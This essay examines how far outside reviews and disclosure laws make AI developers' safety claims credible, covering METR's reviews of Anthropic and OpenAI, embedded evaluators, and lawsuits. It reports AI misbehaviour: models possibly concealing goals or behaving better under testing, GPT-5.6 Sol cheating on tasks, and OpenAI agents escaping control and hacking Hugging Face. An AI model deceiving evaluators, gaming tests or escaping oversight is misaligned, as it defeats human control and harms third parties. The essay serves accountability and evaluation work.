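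METR's team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also let the team talk to Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, about an early version of Opus 4. The risk report and METR's review each went through several revisions before METR published its review on 28 October.

### Four questions about the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, and METR judged them by four criteria. For scope, METR looked at what kind of information the company removed and how much. For justification, it considered whether to accept the company's public reasons. For balance, it weighed the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency. For materiality, it considered whether any of the removed passages affected its disagreements with the report.

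METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which only someone with both versions could confirm. That confirmation assured readers that Anthropic hadn't quietly changed the rest of the text.

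Anthropic said it redacted material to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons applied to the removed passages and that publishing them would plausibly have helped competitors. It judged that publication would have done little for transparency or safety and might even have done some harm.

Only two sets of redacted details mattered to METR's assessment. To judge what Opus 4 could do, METR needed Anthropic's estimate of how much it had increased effective compute to train the model. Effective compute measures how much computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its algorithms. METR also needed to know how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 to decide whether the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1.

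METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold these details but recommended summarising them. The final report therefore states that Anthropic shared a compute estimate with METR. METR couldn't directly verify the estimate, so readers still have to take Anthropic's word that it is accurate.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a redacted passage would undermine a report's conclusion, and that a reviewer would certify 95% of harmless passages and 30% of damaging ones as immaterial. The reviewer's certification then lowers the reader's estimate from 10% to about 3%. If the reviewer avoids quarrels with the company and certifies 80% of damaging passages, the estimate falls only to about 9%.

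### The assurance checklist

Early in the review, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions its assessment depended on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.

Several assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions, so METR asked whether training had rewarded the model for making the text look innocent. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it had never seen the model underperform on purpose in a test, that training hadn't silently reduced any dangerous ability under assessment, and that METR knew of every innovation that would substantially change what the model could do. The final assumption covered anything else researchers would consider essential.

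A checklist like this commits a company to definite statements. Anthropic can leave an awkward fact out of a report without writing anything false, but confirming that no such fact exists would be a false statement. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, which makes it more likely that someone will notice a mistake.

METR then tried to test the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited staff with relevant knowledge to volunteer, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account didn't differ substantially from Anthropic's answers.

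One employee interview is weak confirmation that an answer is true. If one in five knowledgeable employees would recognise a false answer, interviewing one of them at random would expose it 20% of the time. Ten interviews would expose it about 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89. Volunteers aren't a random sample, so these figures may not apply to them.

METR could publish its questions but not Anthropic's answers, though it did describe one answer that turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

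This is the best evidence that the procedure improved the report, because a reader of the first draft could not have discovered the problem. It also shows that a company can give a wrong answer that a reviewer doesn't catch right away. METR requested further details in only five areas, so the answers it accepted without follow-up warrant less confidence.

### What METR disputed

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from both models was low, but it had three significant disagreements with Anthropic's argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might conceal a bad goal without putting any reasoning about it into words, especially if training had discouraged it from writing such thoughts down.

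METR also thought Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested and behave better, which would weaken the tests Anthropic relied on. The third disagreement was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or corrupting its training data. A current model might be able to do either if the company took no precautions.

None of this changed METR's overall conclusion, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. The conclusion therefore does not extend to much more capable models.

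The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. The revisions improved the risk report but also made Anthropic's original work look more careful than it was, and readers know this only because METR published both counts.

### The reviews of 2026

In 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it received on 11 February and one of the version from 3 March. It recommended the first review. Publishing both let readers see what METR thought of Anthropic's argument before Anthropic responded to criticism.

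METR kept the same four criteria for redactions. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version of the sabotage report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with the evidence. It knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. It would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

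METR criticised another Anthropic report from February 2026 more severely. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The evidence included a survey on the use of its model. METR found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

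METR concluded that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion anyway because its own tests and Opus 4.6's record since release suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields. A headline saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate, but readers would have taken it as approval of evidence that METR found inadequate.

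### What a company can stop a reviewer from publishing

For the 2025 review, a non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its text to Anthropic before publication. Anthropic made no changes. METR's understanding that Anthropic would check only for confidential information was informal, and so less binding than a contract.

OpenAI had similar power over METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave METR the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, access to the chain of thought, and updated answers to a questionnaire. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR reported that OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

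OpenAI approved a partly unflattering post. METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating also prevented METR from reliably measuring the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

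This shows that OpenAI tolerated some criticism, but not how often companies block reports, because the public never sees a blocked one. A reviewer can at least describe what it removed from published reports. In a comment about METR's earlier GPT-5 report, Sato listed the redactions as details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report.

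METR negotiated more freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored those models. METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small ones but couldn't make them very hard to stop.

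The companies had no right to approve the public text. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential facts it could publish, and sent all the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

But a company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell why a company is absent from the report. METR may never have invited it, or the company may have refused, or left after seeing an unfavourable private assessment. As in Dye's model, companies with something to hide can stay silent because readers can't distinguish them from those that are silent for innocent reasons. The published findings may also make the industry look better than it is, since the companies with the worst results had the most reason to leave.

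Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR said that, except where noted, nothing they had redacted was important to its conclusions. It mentioned individual redactions only if it considered them highly relevant, and admitted that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note.

METR was unusually frank about its incentives. It wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and some of its judgements. It objected to redactions only when they seemed serious, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

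METR still stood by its conclusions. The admission makes METR more credible overall, because METR gained little by making it. But readers should assume the report understates minor failings and differences between companies.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published an account of the incident and also let researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, the inquiry grew to six days over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

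Readers of OpenAI's account got a second analysis of the agents' behaviour by people who didn't work for the company, and a reason to doubt that its first set of records was complete. If the researchers had stopped after two days as planned, they would have written their report from poorer data and might not have known how much was missing.

The three reviewers couldn't read everything in six days. According to their report, quoted in Mother Jones, they "had to heavily delegate" analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

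OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and its feedback led the researchers to edit the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. This is a weaker assurance than METR gave about GPT-5.6 Sol, when it said it had not changed even the tone. The researchers also acknowledged that they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

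### Promises of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could redact secrets, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

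An evaluator inside a company can see problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do such work, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

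Closer contact may also make evaluators less willing to criticise. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo warned that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff come to see them almost as friends. He also said that auditors can't do their job without talking to people, however many documents they receive.

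The formula 1/(1 − dh) can represent this trade-off, where d is now the probability that a reviewer detects a serious problem and h is the probability that they report it once detected. If an outside reviewer detects 40% of serious problems and reports 95% of those, a reassuring review has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If an embedded reviewer detects 80% and reports 80% of those, the ratio is about 2.8. Readers would be worse off with the embedded reviewer only if friendship or dependence reduced the embedded reviewer's h below about 48%.

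Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work, although it said governments or a shared fund should eventually pay instead.

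Accenture had a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, so a harsh evaluation could cost it both its evaluation fees and some of its other business with Anthropic. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict of interest.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the researchers wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and to accept no reward that depended on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition, but nothing in the announcement suggests that its pay depends on particular findings.

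### The dispute over editorial control

In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies had wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

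Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it would let evaluators it already knew control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

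Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights in some cases, and OpenAI denied only that it wanted approval over the full text, so neither reply contradicts the whole story. Reuters had also seen a contract that could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. The claims about what each company demanded in private still rest on unnamed sources, and the talks had apparently progressed by 8 October.

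Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remained off limits.

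Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. This goes further than the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR set a high bar for objecting to redactions at all. METR still has to decide when a public disagreement is worth the damage to its relationship with Anthropic.

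These terms don't apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. The company is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

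METR is at the third level, and SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is at the first. Anthropic describes both as independent evaluators, but that alone is not a reason to give their reviews equal weight.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems, but each organisation has a different task and terms.

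| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second study of monitoring is only provisionally agreed |
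| Transluce | How good and how complete OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks on site; no published results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Under the redaction terms, which Zvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them.

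A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish the information only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records. If it didn't have those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest that the system was off.

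If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would know something was missing, but not what. A refusal alone is ambiguous, because OpenAI would refuse to attest to a false rumour and might also refuse to attest to an embarrassing truth. Repeated refusals on one subject would be more worrying, especially if Apollo said they prevented it from reaching a conclusion.

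OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees therefore can't safely use this arrangement to report a problem without the company knowing.

Critics argued that OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote where OpenAI acknowledged that METR's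 assessment was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly. The researchers know how outside reviews work at OpenAI, but they may resent losing their jobs.

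OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that they have a procedure for obtaining statements about what they learn informally. These are reasonable arguments for starting with a pilot, but they don't show that the assessors' access resembles an employee's.

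Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is better evidence on that question than the critics' statements. Transluce wants a larger project with OpenAI in 2027, so it has a reason to describe the current one generously, yet it wrote that its access wasn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its six weeks on site were due to begin in early December, so its results couldn't appear before January 2027 unless it published before the six weeks ended.

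### How to read a reviewer's statement

Access is easier to judge when a reviewer lists what it asked for as well as what it received. Transluce has promised to report which of its requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. It will also use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The standard includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest.

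SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure for GPT-6 Astra shows why review time matters. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before release, but SecureBio got four. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, so if it found no problem in Astra, that would be weaker evidence than the same result after a month's work.

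Covering a reviewer's expenses can be a form of payment, even without a fee. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and provide equipment and office space. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it reviews.

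METR is funded independently of AI companies, but it gets some free use of their products and needs their permission to study unreleased models. It has acknowledged that this encourages it to stay on good terms with them. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have also questioned its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Independent funding therefore removes one source of pressure on METR but leaves others, because a company can still damage a reviewer's future work by withdrawing access.

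A company's right to approve a review matters even if the company didn't use it. A reader should check whether the company could block the report or leave the arrangement without notice, and whether the reviewer could disclose that a redaction had weakened its argument. If the statement doesn't explain these terms, a favourable review deserves less weight, because an unfavourable one might not have been published.

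Finally, a reader should check which questions the reviewer didn't assess. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR mainly tested what the model could do and paid less attention to whether it would behave as intended. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess at OpenAI. Zvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments is designed to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

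## Legal penalties for false or misleading disclosures

A company that misleads the public about the safety of its AI can face fines or lawsuits. This threat can make its statements more credible even if no outsider has reviewed the evidence, because the company has a reason not to publish false statements.

### When a false claim pays

For a company that cares only about money, a false claim pays if

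gain > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a false assurance about a model's safety would earn a company an extra $2 million, and the penalty is $10 million. If the company has a 50% chance of being penalized, the expected penalty is $5 million, so it is better off telling the truth. If keeping the evidence secret lowers that chance to 10%, the expected penalty is only $1 million, and lying is more profitable. For the company to be penalized, someone must discover the falsehood, a regulator or investor must sue, and a court must agree with them, so the estimated chance has to account for all three steps.

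In the earlier example of a company denying that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company would publish the denial with probability 0.9 if it was true and 0.6 if it was false. If the threat of a penalty lowers the 0.6 to 0.2, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.5 to 4.5. A reader who started out 50% confident that the denial was true should then be 82% confident instead of 60%. But a penalty does much less to prevent false statements that the company believes.

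### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is about 30 times the estimated compute for DeepSeek-V3's main training stage. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Since companies seldom publish their training compute, outsiders may not know which models qualify. The law requires California's Department of Technology to consider this problem when it recommends changes to the definitions.

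A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and responds to serious incidents. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

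These deadlines make a missing document easier to interpret. A large developer that released a frontier model months before publishing its safety results would now risk a fine. Calling the release a preview wouldn't necessarily protect the developer, because the law exempts outside access only if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a careless claim can still violate the law even if the company sincerely believed it.

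The ban is narrow because of how the law defines catastrophic risk. The risk must be of a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A false energy figure or an inflated mathematics score would normally fall outside the ban, although other consumer protection laws might apply.

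Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and their reasons, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator who obtains it can check whether the explanation was honest, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to compare the two versions. The law also requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can probably leave an awkward detail out of a summary without marking a redaction.

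The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in about 17 hours. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine for one false statement is at most $100,000, although bad publicity and other lawsuits could cost much more. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that breaks the ban doesn't face this fine.

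Legislators had considered a stronger version. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and removed assessments of models used internally from the public disclosure requirements. Large developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential. Readers therefore can't see the summaries for the unreleased models that may pose the greatest risks.

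The law does more to improve detection by protecting employees. A frontier developer can't use a contract to stop staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. A company considering a false statement has to allow for the chance that an employee who knows the truth will report it.

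### The European Union, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators obtain information that the public may never see. Developers of general-purpose models must document facts such as the architecture, number of parameters, training data and compute, and give them to the European Commission's AI Office on request. OpenAI withheld most of these facts about GPT-4. Officials who receive the documentation must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

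The public gets a summary of the training data instead. In the Commission's template, developers state whether they have signed commercial licences with copyright holders. They don't have to give the exact proportions in which they mixed their sources, so the details most useful to competitors stay private.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, treats safety reports in a similar way. A signatory whose model could pose large-scale risks sends the AI Office a detailed report. If others need a summary to assess or reduce the risks, the signatory publishes one, which can leave out sensitive commercial information.

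A developer that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. That is a much stronger deterrent than SB 53's fine, and regulators who can demand the underlying documents are more likely to detect a lie. But the Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so the lack of fines so far is weak evidence that companies have been honest.

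New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that state legislators passed in June 2025 let developers redact trade secrets from their published safety plans, but let the attorney general request a copy with only the redactions required by federal law. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and the legislature had agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Her office announced maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with the 15 days that SB 53 generally allows.

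Illinois' SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but doesn't require an audit. If audits raised the chance of detecting a false statement from 10% to 40%, the same fine would deter lies worth four times as much to the company. A company also can't withdraw from a compulsory audit, as it can from a voluntary review. The benefit to readers will still depend on what the auditors can examine and publish.

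### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The case is partly about OpenAI's public statements. Bonta alleges that the company said it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. He claims that OpenAI instead broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

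Bonta relies on two older areas of law rather than SB 53's penalty clause. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the first claim, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, covers both the allegedly misleading statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The second treats unsafe testing as a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. The Unfair Competition Law isn't limited to catastrophic risks, and a company can break it by making a statement that is likely to deceive the public, even if it didn't intend to.

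One of the strongest facts for the state is OpenAI's own statement that it learned it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That is hard to reconcile with constant human oversight. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that organisations such as METR have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. OpenAI could argue that its oversight was constant but automated, so the exact wording of its assurances will matter, as will how an ordinary reader would have understood them.

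Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is fairly credible, because misstating the admission in a court filing would be risky when OpenAI could produce the correspondence. It is less clear what the number means, and some of the cases may have been minor. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

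The allegation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation needs more caution. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling, says it briefed the attorney general's office several times, and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The company may have cooperated in meetings while withholding documents the state wanted.

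The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem found at every major AI laboratory. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. But Bonta had said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Even if every rival had the same problem, OpenAI's assurances could still have been misleading.

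The state wants changes to OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. In a 1973 case about false sales pitches, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who received them. If a court counted 100,000 people this way, the penalty for one defendant could reach $250 million, compared with $25,000 if it counted ten published statements instead.

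No court has ruled on the claims yet, and an attorney general has an interest in presenting the strongest case. But Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow warned that a settlement before trial could prevent this. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, which would make later investigations easier.

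Florida challenged OpenAI's safety claims in court before California did. It sued the company and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida case concerns harm to ChatGPT users, whereas much of the evidence in the California case concerns what happened inside OpenAI before release.

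### Federal investigations and AI washing

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* explains that the consumer protection law the FTC enforces bans unfair and deceptive practices, which can include misleading the public about what a product can do.

By mid-October 2026, the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Investigators could therefore compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that the FTC confirmed the inquiry but didn't say whether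 it had found any violations. The investigation is only weak evidence against either company, since a regulator can investigate before it knows whether anyone has broken the law.

In 2025, the FTC acted on a simpler performance claim. It alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although an independent test on general text had found 53% accuracy. Outsiders could find the discrepancy by running the detector themselves.

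The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, has brought cases over "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI to attract investors or clients. In March 2024, two investment advisers agreed to pay penalties, Delphia $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in AI-based investment decisions, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

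The SEC later brought a case against Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders. The agency found that Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers when most orders still needed human help. Presto paid no penalty, partly because of its poor finances. In 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors did most of the work by hand.

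These cases show that regulators will act on false claims about AI, but they mostly concern facts that are fairly simple to check, such as whether a firm used its clients' data or whether people were filling in forms. It is much harder to prove that a developer's judgement of a model's catastrophic risk was false, especially if its experts disagreed. The cases therefore give a reader more reason to trust a company's statement that it ran a certain test than its conclusion that the result was reassuring.

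### Why share-offering documents carry more liability

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public normally has to file a registration statement with the SEC, describing its business, finances and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if this document contains a materially false statement or leaves out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They generally don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them or that they read the false passage. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated the claims with reasonable care.

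An investor who sues over a blog post usually has a harder task. Under the main US rule against securities fraud, the investor has to show that the company knowingly or recklessly deceived people, and that the false statement affected their investment and caused a loss. Someone who read the post but owns no shares can't use this rule.

The amounts can also be much larger than a fine under SB 53. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of shares and the price falls by 20% when investors learn that a claim in the registration statement was false. If all the original buyers still hold their shares and the false claim explains the whole fall, they have lost $2 billion, which is 2,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

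Anthropic publicly filed a registration statement before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its warning that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress therefore carries more legal risk than the same words would in a blog post. OpenAI would face the same kind of liability for any registration statement under which it sold shares.

Companies list risks partly to protect themselves, because investors who were warned find it harder to claim that they were misled. A risk section is therefore likely to mention many things that never happen. But describing something as a risk doesn't always protect a company. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that investors could sue over warnings that presented a security problem as only a possibility when, they alleged, it had already happened. Anthropic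 could face the same objection if it had already met its definition when it published the warning.

### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies can reasonably object that a disclosure law may destroy the trade secrets it forces them to reveal. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public, and competitors will still know it even if the company later wins in court. SB 53 and the EU rules partly accommodate this objection by allowing redactions or confidential submissions.

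California's training-data law, AB 2013, offers less protection and has no general exception for trade secrets. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) explains that the law requires developers to publish information about their training data from January 2026. Developers have to summarise their datasets, including where the data came from, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it includes copyrighted material.

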